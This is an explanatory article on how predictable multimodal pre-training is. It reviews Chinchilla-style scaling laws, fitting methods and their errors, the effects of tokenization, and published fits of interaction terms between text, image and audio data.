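# How predictable is multimodal pre-training? Scaling exponents, abrupt transitions and the limits of forecasting

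## What a scaling law predicts, and what joint training adds

Multimodal pre-training is the long first stage of building a model, in which a developer trains one neural network on a mixture of text, images, audio or video before tuning it for any particular task. Few developers can afford to repeat a large run, so they first train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. They developed the current form of this method for text-only models between 2020 and 2022. It is less clear how well the method works for multimodal models, partly because "predictable" can mean several things.

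### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

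The law relates this loss to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of training tokens D. Together, N and D determine the compute C, counted in floating-point operations. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the corrections to the parameters takes about four more, so C ≈ 6ND.

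Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of text models falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two factors are not the bottleneck. Each doubling of a factor therefore multiplies the loss by a constant, which was about 0.95 for parameters in their fit. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models, with the number of parameters N growing as C^0.73, where C is compute.

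Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 text models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the model and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same compute on 300 billion tokens.

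### The standard law, term by term

The formula that came out of the Chinchilla work is now the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters to approximate an ideal predictor, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The loss exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set their scale.

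The published Chinchilla fit has E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the parameter term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by about 18%. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, for a total loss of 1.921. Gopher, which had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on, has a smaller parameter term (0.053) but a larger data term (0.221), for a total loss of 1.967.

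### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose the budget C is fixed. Every increase in N then has to come out of D, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, a one per cent increase in parameters and a one per cent increase in tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

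N = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β)

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) does not depend on the budget. The allocation exponents a and b add up to one. Note that α, which belongs to the parameters, sits on top in the exponent for tokens. If the parameter term shrinks quickly, a modest increase in N is enough to keep it in balance and most of the growth should go to data.

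With the Chinchilla values, a = 0.285/(0.339 + 0.285) ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ 0.54. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 2.9 times larger and train on about 3.5 times as many tokens. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, it would be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

### Fitting the law to real runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. In one, they trained models of many sizes, plotted each model's loss against the compute used so far, and identified the size with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

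Equal-compute curves, or IsoFLOP profiles, instead hold the compute budget fixed. The developer trains models of different sizes and adjusts the number of tokens so that 6ND stays the same. Loss is higher for models that are too small, because they lack capacity, and for models that are too large, because they are trained on too little data. The losses therefore form a valley when plotted against log N, and a parabola fitted to the points locates the bottom. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets. When the nine best sizes are plotted against budget on logarithmic axes, the slope of the line fitted to them is a. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure for a model of text and images, and cross-checks the result against the lower edge of the training curves.

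The direct method fits all five constants to every run at once. For Chinchilla the three methods gave a = 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

The a ≈ 0.46 above is partly the result of a fitting error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, refitted the law and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, hence a ≈ 0.51. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with the model as built. The 0.46 is therefore useful for checking the algebra, but it describes text models poorly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter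 counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used.

The parabola method is also biased when α and β differ, because it fits a symmetric curve to a lopsided valley. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that it then gets the best sizes wrong even on noise-free artificial data. With Chinchilla's exponents, and model sizes from a sixteenth of the optimum to sixteen times it, the error was about 4%. The error grows with the gap between the exponents, and Czech and colleagues point out that wide gaps are more common in multimodal work. Outsiders can rarely check other papers' fits as Besiroglu and colleagues checked Chinchilla's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that they often leave out details needed to reproduce the fits.

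### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

In joint training, researchers must decide what counts as a token, which they rarely have to think about in text-only work. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), an early extension of scaling laws beyond text, fed some images to the network as one token per color value per pixel, or 3,072 tokens for a picture of 32×32 pixels. To use fewer tokens, other schemes pass the image through a separately trained tokenizer, which replaces each region with a code from a fixed vocabulary, or cut it into square patches that the network reads directly as lists of numbers. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) cut images of 224×224 pixels into patches of 14×14, or 256 per image. Audio tokenizers divide a recording by time. The one used in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal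 Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) produces 40 tokens per second, or 2,400 for a minute of speech.

A native multimodal model is trained from scratch on all its modalities, without a pre-trained language model or image encoder. In early fusion, one network processes text tokens and image patches together from the first layer. In late fusion, each modality first passes through its own encoder, and the network combines the results in a later layer. The image encoder also uses compute, so the 6ND estimate of training compute needs an extra six operations per encoder parameter for each image token.

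Many recent multimodal models are also mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. The models of Khandelwal and colleagues have 16 such experts and use two of them per token, plus one that every token shares. This design lets a model hold many parameters without using all of them on every token, and it can reduce interference between images and text by processing them in different experts. It also makes the parameter count N in the scaling law ambiguous. Khandelwal and colleagues count all parameters, while Shukor and colleagues count only the active ones.

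A jointly trained model has a separate loss for each modality. Each loss can have its own E, A, B, α and β, but all of them share the same model size N, so the best size for text may not be the best for images. Training on data from one modality can also lower or raise the loss on another, and the standard formula has no term for this effect.

Losses measured with different tokenizers cannot be compared directly. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, which is 8.3 nats for 4,000 tokens and 11.8 for 131,000. The model with the smaller vocabulary looks better, though neither has learned anything. The irreducible loss, E, also depends on the encoding as well as on the data. Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64×64 images once as 256 tokens and once as 1,024, and their fitted irreducible loss was 3.99 nats per token for the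 coarse encoding and 3.07 for the fine one. Per image, the order reverses, with about 1,020 nats for the coarse encoding and 3,140 for the fine one.

For text, the usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. This helps, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even untrained models score better on this measure with some tokenizers than with others. On English web text, a vocabulary of around 24,000 scores best. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained 988 text models and found that the best model size tracks the number of bytes in the training data, so "20 tokens per parameter" holds only for tokenizers with about as many bytes per token as the one used to derive it. Images and audio lack this common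 unit, since the number of bytes in an image depends on its resolution and file format. Some models don't predict image tokens at all. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is trained to remove noise from images and scored by squared error, which has no fixed conversion to nats.

### What there is to predict

A planner may want to predict the final loss, the best split of compute between parameters and data, or the finished model's benchmark scores. Loss is the easiest of these to predict. The best split is harder because loss changes very little near the optimum. At Chinchilla's budget, the original constants put the best size at about 41 billion parameters, with a loss of 1.918, while the 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues chose give 1.921. A model 70% larger than the optimum raises the loss by less than 0.2%, so a little noise in the measured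 losses can move the estimated optimum a long way. Even so, a well-split run in this example could reach a loss of 1.921 with about 9% less compute.

The scaling law has no term for benchmark scores, so it does not predict them directly. Henighan and colleagues found that image models given further training on labeled pictures kept improving at classification even where their loss at generating images had nearly stopped falling.

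A change can be abrupt in three senses. It can be abrupt across model sizes, as when every model below some size fails at a task and every model above it succeeds. This is the worst case for forecasting, because the small runs a forecast is based on may all lie below the jump. A change can also be abrupt across amounts of data, when models of the same size turn out very differently after training on slightly more tokens or a slightly larger share of one modality. Finally, it can be abrupt within a single run, when the loss stays flat and then drops within a short stretch of training. Even then, the final loss may still land on the predicted curve.

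A sudden drop during training is not in itself evidence of a jump across amounts of data, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished short run. The checkpoint's loss is higher because its learning rate has not yet come down. Extrapolation can also go wrong without a jump. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in their results, and straight-line fits to the smallest, middle and largest budgets gave different projections.

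Irreducible loss is easily confused with irreducible unpredictability. A model that predicts tosses of a fair coin can do no better than assign each side a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. More training can't lower that loss, but anyone can forecast it exactly. Irreducible unpredictability is the spread among runs that share every setting except the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Khandelwal and colleagues ran their smallest and largest models with three seeds each, and validation loss varied by less than 0.3%. Three seeds is a small sample, and they checked average loss, not benchmark scores.

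A forecast can also miss because the small runs do not determine the curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's, and looked for other versions of the law that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range comes from imperfect fitting programs. More runs and better fits can reduce this uncertainty, but the spread between seeds would remain even if the law were known exactly.

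Published results on joint training support four views, which are not mutually exclusive. The first and most optimistic is that joint training follows the same smooth power laws as text. The second is that it is predictable, but with exponents that differ by modality and mixture. The third is that a smooth average loss hides abrupt changes. The fourth is that the outcome is partly random, so even a perfect law would forecast a range of results.

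## The view that multimodal models follow the same smooth power laws as language models

Planning would be easiest if three things held when images or sound were added to the training data: the standard law still fit, its exponents stayed close to those of text, and a curve fitted to small runs predicted the results of a large one. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Multimodal runs could follow the formula exactly but with exponents quite unlike those of text. They could also match the text exponents at the sizes researchers have tried and then depart from the curve at larger sizes.

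### One architecture, many kinds of data

The idea that one law covers every modality dates from 2020. Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, to predict the next token in several kinds of data besides text. The data included web images shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, larger images compressed into codes, about 100 hours of web video in 16-frame clips, computer-generated mathematics problems, and pictures paired with captions. For language, they used existing results from GPT-3, published the same year.

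In each new domain, the loss fell with compute as a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^γ

The constant L∞ corresponds to the irreducible loss E. The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, the average number of nats lost by using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. This assumes that a large enough transformer could learn the data perfectly. On 8×8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the irreducible loss of roughly 600, and the reducible loss was still falling along the same trend line.

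All these domains shared the shape of the curve, but not its speed. The exponent γ was 0.19 for 8×8 images, 0.16 for 16×16 and 0.10 for 32×32, with video at 0.14 and the text-and-image models at 0.15 to 0.16. Over a long extrapolation such gaps matter a great deal. Taken at face value, the fits put the compute needed to get within one nat of the floor at 1,900 petaflop-days for an 8×8 image and 2.7×10^26 for a 32×32 one. (A petaflop-day is about 8.6×10^19 operations.)

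The relation between compute and best model size was much closer to universal. In every domain the best N grew as a power of C, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75. Henighan and colleagues summarized this as about 0.7, which means that the number of training tokens should grow only as N^0.4. They had not expected the exponent to depend so little on the data, and they offered no explanation. "Nearly universal" is a fair but loose description, because over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.64 and 0.75 give model sizes that differ by a factor of almost three. The value of 0.7 is also no longer accepted for text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 to small models and to a parameter count that left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of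 numbers. Henighan and colleagues counted parameters the same way, so some of the agreement between domains may come from the shared method.

Henighan and colleagues also evaluated the 32×32 models on a thousand individual test images, and for nearly every image the loss varied smoothly with model size. This is their best evidence that the smooth average does not hide irregular results on single examples, although the test covered only images and compared model sizes, not points in training.

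Only the captioned pictures combined language with images. Separate models predicted the picture from the caption and the caption from the picture, because a single model for both had done poorly in preliminary experiments. The drop in image loss from having the caption grew smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and reached about 8 nats at a billion parameters. The total loss on a picture was more than 6,000 nats, so the caption reduced it by about 0.1%. A smooth curve for the total loss is weak evidence about such a small part of it.

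Henighan and colleagues also pointed out that their own trends cannot all continue. If model size N grows with compute C as C^0.7, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.3. At some point, the loss predicted from compute must then fall below the lowest loss that their separate trend of loss against data allows for that many tokens. One of the trends must break at or before this crossing. They could not say where the crossing would be, because changing the allocation exponent by 5% moves it a long way.

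### Text and images in one model

The strongest evidence for native multimodal models comes from 457 models that Shukor and colleagues trained. These have 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. They include early-fusion and late-fusion models, and mixtures of experts as well as dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. In the standard data mixture, 45% of the samples are image–caption pairs, 45% are interleaved documents (web pages with text and pictures in their original order) and 10% are plain text. Each run kept its learning rate constant and then lowered it in a final phase, so the power-law fit uses the losses of finished models.

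The models take in images but produce only text, so their loss measures only how well they predict words, with or without images. Shukor and colleagues averaged this loss over held-out data of the three kinds. The caption data for this test came from a private collection, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement exactly.

Fitting the standard scaling law to the dense early-fusion runs gave E = 1.904, α = 0.301 and β = 0.335. The optimal model size grew as C^0.526 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.473, where C is training compute. Shukor and colleagues compared these values with the published Chinchilla fit, which has a model-size exponent of 0.46, and concluded that native multimodal models scale much as language models do.

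The multimodal law is even closer to the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, in which a is 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02 and β is larger than α, as in the multimodal law. The correction also weakens the argument by Shukor and colleagues that the best multimodal model is larger than the best text model for the same compute. They based this on 0.526 being more than 0.46, but it is barely more than 0.513. A larger exponent also isn't enough to show that the best model is larger, because it gives only the rate at which the best size grows, and the size itself also depends on the constants A and B.

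Whether the network combined the modalities early or late made little difference to the rate of improvement. Fitted as a plain power of compute, the average loss had an exponent of 0.0492 with early fusion and 0.0494 with late fusion. The best late-fusion models had more parameters and saw fewer tokens than the best early-fusion models. It is unclear how quickly this difference grows with compute, because the paper's table gives an exponent of 0.636 for the late-fusion parameter count, but its reported ratio of parameters to tokens grows as C^0.076, where C is compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.54.

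Shukor and colleagues also trained 76 models on each of four data mixtures. The smooth trend held in all of them, with the exponent a between 0.518 and 0.582. The two mixtures with the most captions had the lowest values. Caption data contain more image tokens than text tokens, and Shukor and colleagues suggest that when there are many image tokens, training for longer lowers the loss faster than using a larger model.

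### The comparison with GPT-3

Shukor and colleagues also found that their average loss fell with compute as C^(−0.049), compared with C^(−0.048) for GPT-3. They estimated their exponent by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to the lowest loss reached at each compute budget, excluding budgets below 3×10^19 operations. Neither this fit nor GPT-3's has an E term, so in both the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows.

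The law in N and D from the same runs implies a very different rate for the reducible part. At the best split the parameter and data terms stay in a fixed proportion, so the whole reducible loss falls as N^(−α). Since N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), this gives

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

For the multimodal law, γ = (0.301 × 0.335)/0.636 ≈ 0.16, more than three times 0.049. Both numbers describe the same curve. The slope of the full loss on logarithmic axes is

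−d ln L/d ln C = γ·(L − E)/L

so the smaller exponent is γ multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. At 10^21 operations the fitted line gives a loss of about 2.74. With a floor of 1.90, the reducible share is about 31%, and 0.16 times 0.31 is roughly 0.05.

Many combinations of γ and reducible share give a product near 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys text-only studies, and nearly all of those that fit a power law without a floor report an exponent of about 0.05. Pearce and Song describe the same contrast between the two classic text studies. Kaplan and colleagues, who used no floor, found an exponent of 0.057, while Chinchilla, which included one, gives 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose constants one uses. Pearce and Song advise including the floor.

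The multimodal fits show that the no-floor exponent can mislead in both directions. In the table, the values of γ are calculated from α and β, and everything else comes from Shukor and colleagues.

| Early-fusion fit | E | α | β | γ (reducible loss) | Exponent without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, text | 2.222 | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.161 | 0.042 |
| Dense, image captions | 1.569 | 0.311 | 0.339 | 0.162 | 0.061 |
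| Dense, interleaved documents | 1.966 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Dense, average | 1.904 | 0.301 | 0.335 | 0.159 | 0.049 |
| Mixture of experts, average | 2.158 | 0.710 | 0.372 | 0.244 | 0.047 |

The values of γ for captions and text are practically equal. Captions have a lower floor, so a larger share of their loss is still reducible and the total falls more steeply. This makes the no-floor exponent in the last column almost one and a half times as large for captions as for text, and Shukor and colleagues describe caption learning as faster. The no-floor exponent can also obscure a difference. The mixture of experts has a γ one and a half times that of the dense models, but its no-floor exponent is almost the same, which Shukor and colleagues take as a sign that the two architectures scale similarly. The best split for the mixture of experts is different too, with active parameters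 growing as C^0.361 and tokens as C^0.656.

A fair comparison with text uses γ on both sides. It is about 0.16 for dense joint training and 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. These similar values support the optimistic view, but the match with GPT-3 is a poor argument for it.

The choice of formula also affects forecasts. Shukor and colleagues give the law without a floor as L = 29.574·C^(−0.0492). It reaches 1.904, the floor of their other law, at about 1.6×10^24 operations. That is roughly 200 times the compute used to train a model with 3.35 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which is about as far as the dense runs go. The law with a floor still predicts a loss above 1.904 at that scale, so the two formulas disagree well before it, although both fit the measured runs.

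### How firmly the runs fix the law

Shukor and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how much the constants depend on the particular runs. They resampled the runs with replacement and refitted the law 100 times. The means and standard deviations were 0.298 ± 0.101 for α, 0.332 ± 0.029 for β and 0.543 ± 0.088 for a. The standard deviation for α is about a third of its mean, which they attribute to having fewer model sizes than token counts. The dense early-fusion models come in only six sizes, from 275 million to 3.35 billion parameters.

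The uncertainty in the exponent a matters most for planning. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.543 implies a model about 12 times larger, but one standard deviation either way gives anything from 8 to 18 times. That range for a, from 0.455 to 0.631, includes both the original and the corrected Chinchilla values. The result therefore agrees with those for text, but this is a weak test because quite different exponents would have agreed as well. The fitted α ranged from 0.253 to 0.328 across the four mixtures, a gap smaller than one bootstrap standard deviation, so these fits can't establish whether the mixture has an effect.

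The fitted floors are another reason not to rely on single constants. E is 1.904 for dense models and 2.158 for mixtures of experts, but the two were trained and tested on the same data and would share a floor if E depended only on the data. The mixtures of experts also reached lower losses than dense models with the same number of active parameters, despite their higher floor. The most likely explanation is that E, A and α trade off against one another in the fit, because over a limited range a higher floor with a faster approach to it can look the same as a lower floor with a slower approach.

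Forecasts can be accurate despite this if they stay near the data. Shukor and colleagues used smaller models to predict the loss of a held-out model with 8 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.55%. The average error on the runs used in the fit was 0.86%, and they note that the law is more accurate at larger budgets. On their no-floor line, tenfold compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so an error of 0.55% is about the change in loss from 12% more compute. However, the held-out model is only about 2.4 times larger than the largest dense early-fusion model in the fit. Scaling laws for text and code have been tested much further beyond the fitted data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase, using a power law with a floor and models trained with at most a ten-thousandth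 of its compute. Shukor and colleagues leave open whether their law holds for extremely large models and how well loss predicts benchmark performance.

### Separate frontiers for text and multimodal data

An average over several kinds of data can hide differences between them, so Wu and colleagues fitted text and multimodal data separately. They trained early-fusion mixtures of experts in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The largest runs used 250 billion text tokens and 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, giving a ratio r of multimodal to text tokens of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. For each kind of data, they counted only the compute used on that kind's tokens and found the lowest loss at each compute budget. They call the resulting curve a frontier.

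Both frontiers followed a power law with a floor, which supports the optimistic view. For text, the best model size grew as about C^0.65 whatever the mixture. For multimodal data, the exponent fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as r rose from 0.1 to 0.3. With a hundred times more compute, the best model would be 24 times larger under the first exponent and 18 times larger under the second. These exponents are all well above the 0.361 that Shukor and colleagues found for their own mixtures of experts, so although both studies found smooth curves, they imply different ways of dividing compute between model size and training data.

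The shift from 0.686 to 0.622 looks less certain given how Wu and colleagues measured it. They used smoothed training loss as a proxy for loss on held-out data and took readings at many points along each run. The learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so these points are comparable with one another but not with finished models. Wu and colleagues estimated each exponent in two ways, from parabolas and from the lower edge of the training curves. Both estimates come from the same runs, and they describe the agreement between them as a check on sensitivity, not an independent confirmation. They also accepted any budget at which at least three model sizes overlapped. A parabola can pass exactly through three points however noisy they are, so with only three sizes the fit can't reveal errors.

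Wu and colleagues have changed their account of the shift. In their first abstract, posted in July 2026, they called the multimodal allocation "highly sensitive" to the composition of the data and promised precise configurations of model size, token count and mixture. In the revised abstract of October, they report that the exponent decreases "modestly" with the multimodal ratio. The revision is not quite consistent, since its conclusion still has multimodal scaling depending "heavily" on that ratio. The numbers fit the milder wording better. Someone who read only the first abstract would take the paper as evidence against a common law, but the revised figures are compatible with a single rule that needs small corrections.

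Mixing in multimodal data did carry a cost for text. To measure it, Wu and colleagues fitted the text losses of all four mixtures together with the law

L_text = E + (K(r)/C)^κ

in which every mixture has the same floor E and the same exponent κ, and only the scale K(r) depends on the ratio. Two mixtures then reach the same loss when C/K(r) is the same for both. A run with ratio r therefore needs K(r)/K(0) times the compute of a text-only run. The extra compute comes to 4.7% at a ratio of 0.1, 9.8% at 0.2 and 16.9% at 0.3. Wu and colleagues present this as a compensation rule: a developer who adds visual data can keep the text loss where it was by enlarging the budget accordingly. On benchmarks the cost does not show. With text tokens fixed at 250 billion, the largest model averaged 44.8 on 16 text benchmarks without multimodal data and 46.0 with 75 billion multimodal tokens added, though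 the second run also used more compute in total.

The percentages are the same at every budget only because the formula uses the same floor and exponent for every mixture. If either changed with the mixture, the penalty for adding images would grow or shrink with scale, and a rule taken from models of up to 3 billion active parameters would give the wrong budget for a much larger one. Wu and colleagues also tie each percentage to the mixture they tested and do not assume that the penalty varies smoothly between mixtures. A penalty of this kind is compatible with the optimistic view, since the curve keeps its shape and only moves sideways. But a law fitted to text alone can't predict how far it moves, so a developer has to measure that in small runs on the mixture itself.

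## The view that scaling is predictable only with terms for how modalities interact

Joint training may still be predictable if the scaling law includes terms for how the modalities affect one another, such as the decline in text performance that Wu and colleagues measured. Researchers have proposed several such laws since 2023, and most of them forecast losses well. It is harder to show that their interaction terms measure properties of text, images and sound in general, and not just of the models and data used to fit them.

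### A gain that stays and a cost that shrinks

This line of work began with Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. In more than 250 training runs, they trained models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. Their seven modalities were text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of characters. They fitted the standard law to each modality separately and found values of α from 0.12 for captioned images to 0.37 for code and molecules. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the parameter term by 8% for captioned images and by 23% for code and molecules.

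They then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, always half and half, and fitted a law for the joint loss:

L_ij = ½·[L_i(N, D_i) + L_j(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^(α_ij) + B_ij/D^(β_ij)

Here D is the total number of tokens, D_i + D_j. The bracket averages the losses that two separate models would reach. C_ij is the most that joint training can gain from information the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow, while C_ij stays the same. A pair can therefore start out in competition and end in synergy. The crossing point, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier, is where gain and cost cancel:

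C_ij = A_ij/N^(α_ij) + B_ij/D^(β_ij)

The baseline is two models of size N, each trained on its own half of the data. Together they use as much compute as the joint model but have twice as many parameters.

Many combinations of N and D lie on the barrier, and the cheapest is the one that minimizes 6ND. At that point the two competition terms satisfy the same balance as in an ordinary compute budget, α_ij·A_ij/N^(α_ij) = β_ij·B_ij/D^(β_ij). Putting this into the barrier equation gives

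N = [A_ij·(α_ij + β_ij)/(β_ij·C_ij)]^(1/α_ij)

The exponent 1/α_ij makes the estimated model size very sensitive to errors in the fit. If α_ij were 0.3, an estimate of C_ij that was 10% too low would make the estimated size 42% too high.

For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model, the nearest standard architecture, on 50 billion tokens to leave some margin. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on speech alone and on text alone. The joint model crossed the barrier, as predicted.

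This was a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the fits had 6.7 billion parameters. But the test checked only which side of the barrier one model fell on. The result would have been the same with a barrier at 15 billion parameters, so it does not confirm the estimate of 28.35 billion. The plot of the result is also confusing, because its caption puts success below 1. The plotted ratio is the separate models' average divided by the joint model's value, which should rise above 1 when joint training does better.

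Because every mixture was half and half, the law can't be used to forecast a run with 90% text. It also describes only the average of the two losses, so it wouldn't show whether one modality's loss rose while the other's fell. Ma and Narayanan (2026) write in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that no earlier study varied the share of paired data while holding the amount of each modality fixed. When they varied it in small labeled classification tasks, more pairing lowered the loss. A single constant for each pair of modalities doesn't capture this effect, although nobody has yet measured its size in pre-training.

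### Effective parameters and effective data

Khandelwal and colleagues trained 268 mixture-of-experts models to study uneven mixtures, a third modality and repeated data. The models came in six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, and each was trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The image data were captioned pictures, half with the caption first and half with the picture first. Half of the audio data was speech alone, and half combined speech with text. Some runs used a single modality. Others mixed 5% to 25% images or audio into text, combined two modalities in equal parts, or added 50 billion tokens of images and audio to 100 billion tokens of text.

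Their law keeps the standard form for each modality m but replaces the parameter and token counts with effective ones:

L_m = E_m + A_m/(N_eff)^(α_m) + B_m/(D_eff)^(β_m)

Effective parameters measure how much of the network is available to one modality when it has to share. If h_m is that modality's share of the training tokens, then

N_eff = N·exp(c_m·(1 − h_m))

A negative c_m means that other data reduce the usable capacity. Each extra percentage point of other data shrinks N_eff by the same proportion.

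The token count needs two corrections. One is for repetition, since a second pass over the same pictures teaches the model less than new pictures would. With r passes over U unique tokens, the data are worth U·φ(r) fresh tokens, where

φ(r) = 1 + R·(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

The first pass counts in full, each later one counts for less, and the total never exceeds 1 + R passes' worth. The other correction is for transfer. Every other modality k multiplies the effective data by exp(v·h_k), where the coefficient v depends on both modalities and on the direction. The full expression is

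D_eff = U_m·φ_m(r_m)·exp(Σ v_(k→m)·h_k)

A simpler design would add or subtract a fixed fraction of a token for every token of another modality. Khandelwal and colleagues rejected it because it could give a small modality in a large mixture a negative amount of data, whereas the exponential form is always positive.

The law has 26 fitted constants. The table gives those that govern scaling and interaction. The last three columns hold the transfer coefficients, where a negative value means interference.

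| Loss on | α | β | Capacity c | Repetition R | From text | From images | From audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.337 | 0.337 | −0.457 | – | – | −0.558 | +0.146 |
| Images | 0.568 | 0.508 | −0.846 | 0.998 | −0.583 | – | +0.130 |
| Audio | 0.324 | 0.519 | −1.873 | 1.758 | −0.102 | −0.795 | – |

Suppose a modality makes up 10% of the mixture, so that 1 − h_m = 0.9. For text, the model's effective size, N_eff, is N·exp(−0.457 × 0.9), or about 0.66N. For images it is 0.47N, and for audio only 0.19N. To offset the dilution by size alone, a developer would need a model about 1.5 times as large for text, twice as large for images and more than five times as large for audio. The effect on the loss is smaller because N_eff is raised to the power α, so the parameter term grows by about 15% for text, around 50% for images and just over 70% for audio. The text figures are extrapolations,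 since text made up at least half of every mixture that contained it.

The transfer terms work the same way. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images are one eleventh of the mixture. The factor on the text data is exp(−0.558/11), or about 0.95, so the images reduce the effective text data by roughly 50 billion tokens.

In the fitted curves, a second pass over image data is worth 63% as much as a pass over fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. Audio loses value more slowly, with the third pass worth 43% and the fifth 14%. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that more than two passes are rarely worth the compute. That conclusion fits images better than audio, and their own planning example for a model with 120 billion parameters repeats its audio 5.3 times. Earlier work on text found almost no harm from up to four passes. The difference may be partly due to architecture,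 because mixtures of experts overfit repeated text faster than dense models do.

### How well the runs pin down the interactions

Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law many times, leaving out one of the middle model sizes, using random subsets with 90% of the runs, or using only the smaller models. The estimated effects of audio on text and on images had standard deviations larger than their means, and the effect on images changed sign in the random subsets, so the researchers treat audio as having no measurable effect on text or images. The effect of text on audio is also uncertain. It is −0.10 in the main fit but averages −0.24 over the random subsets and −0.41 over the fits that leave out a size. The estimates of interference from images to audio and from text to images are much more consistent, at −0.80 ± 0.09 and −0.65 ± 0.09 across the fits that leave out a size.

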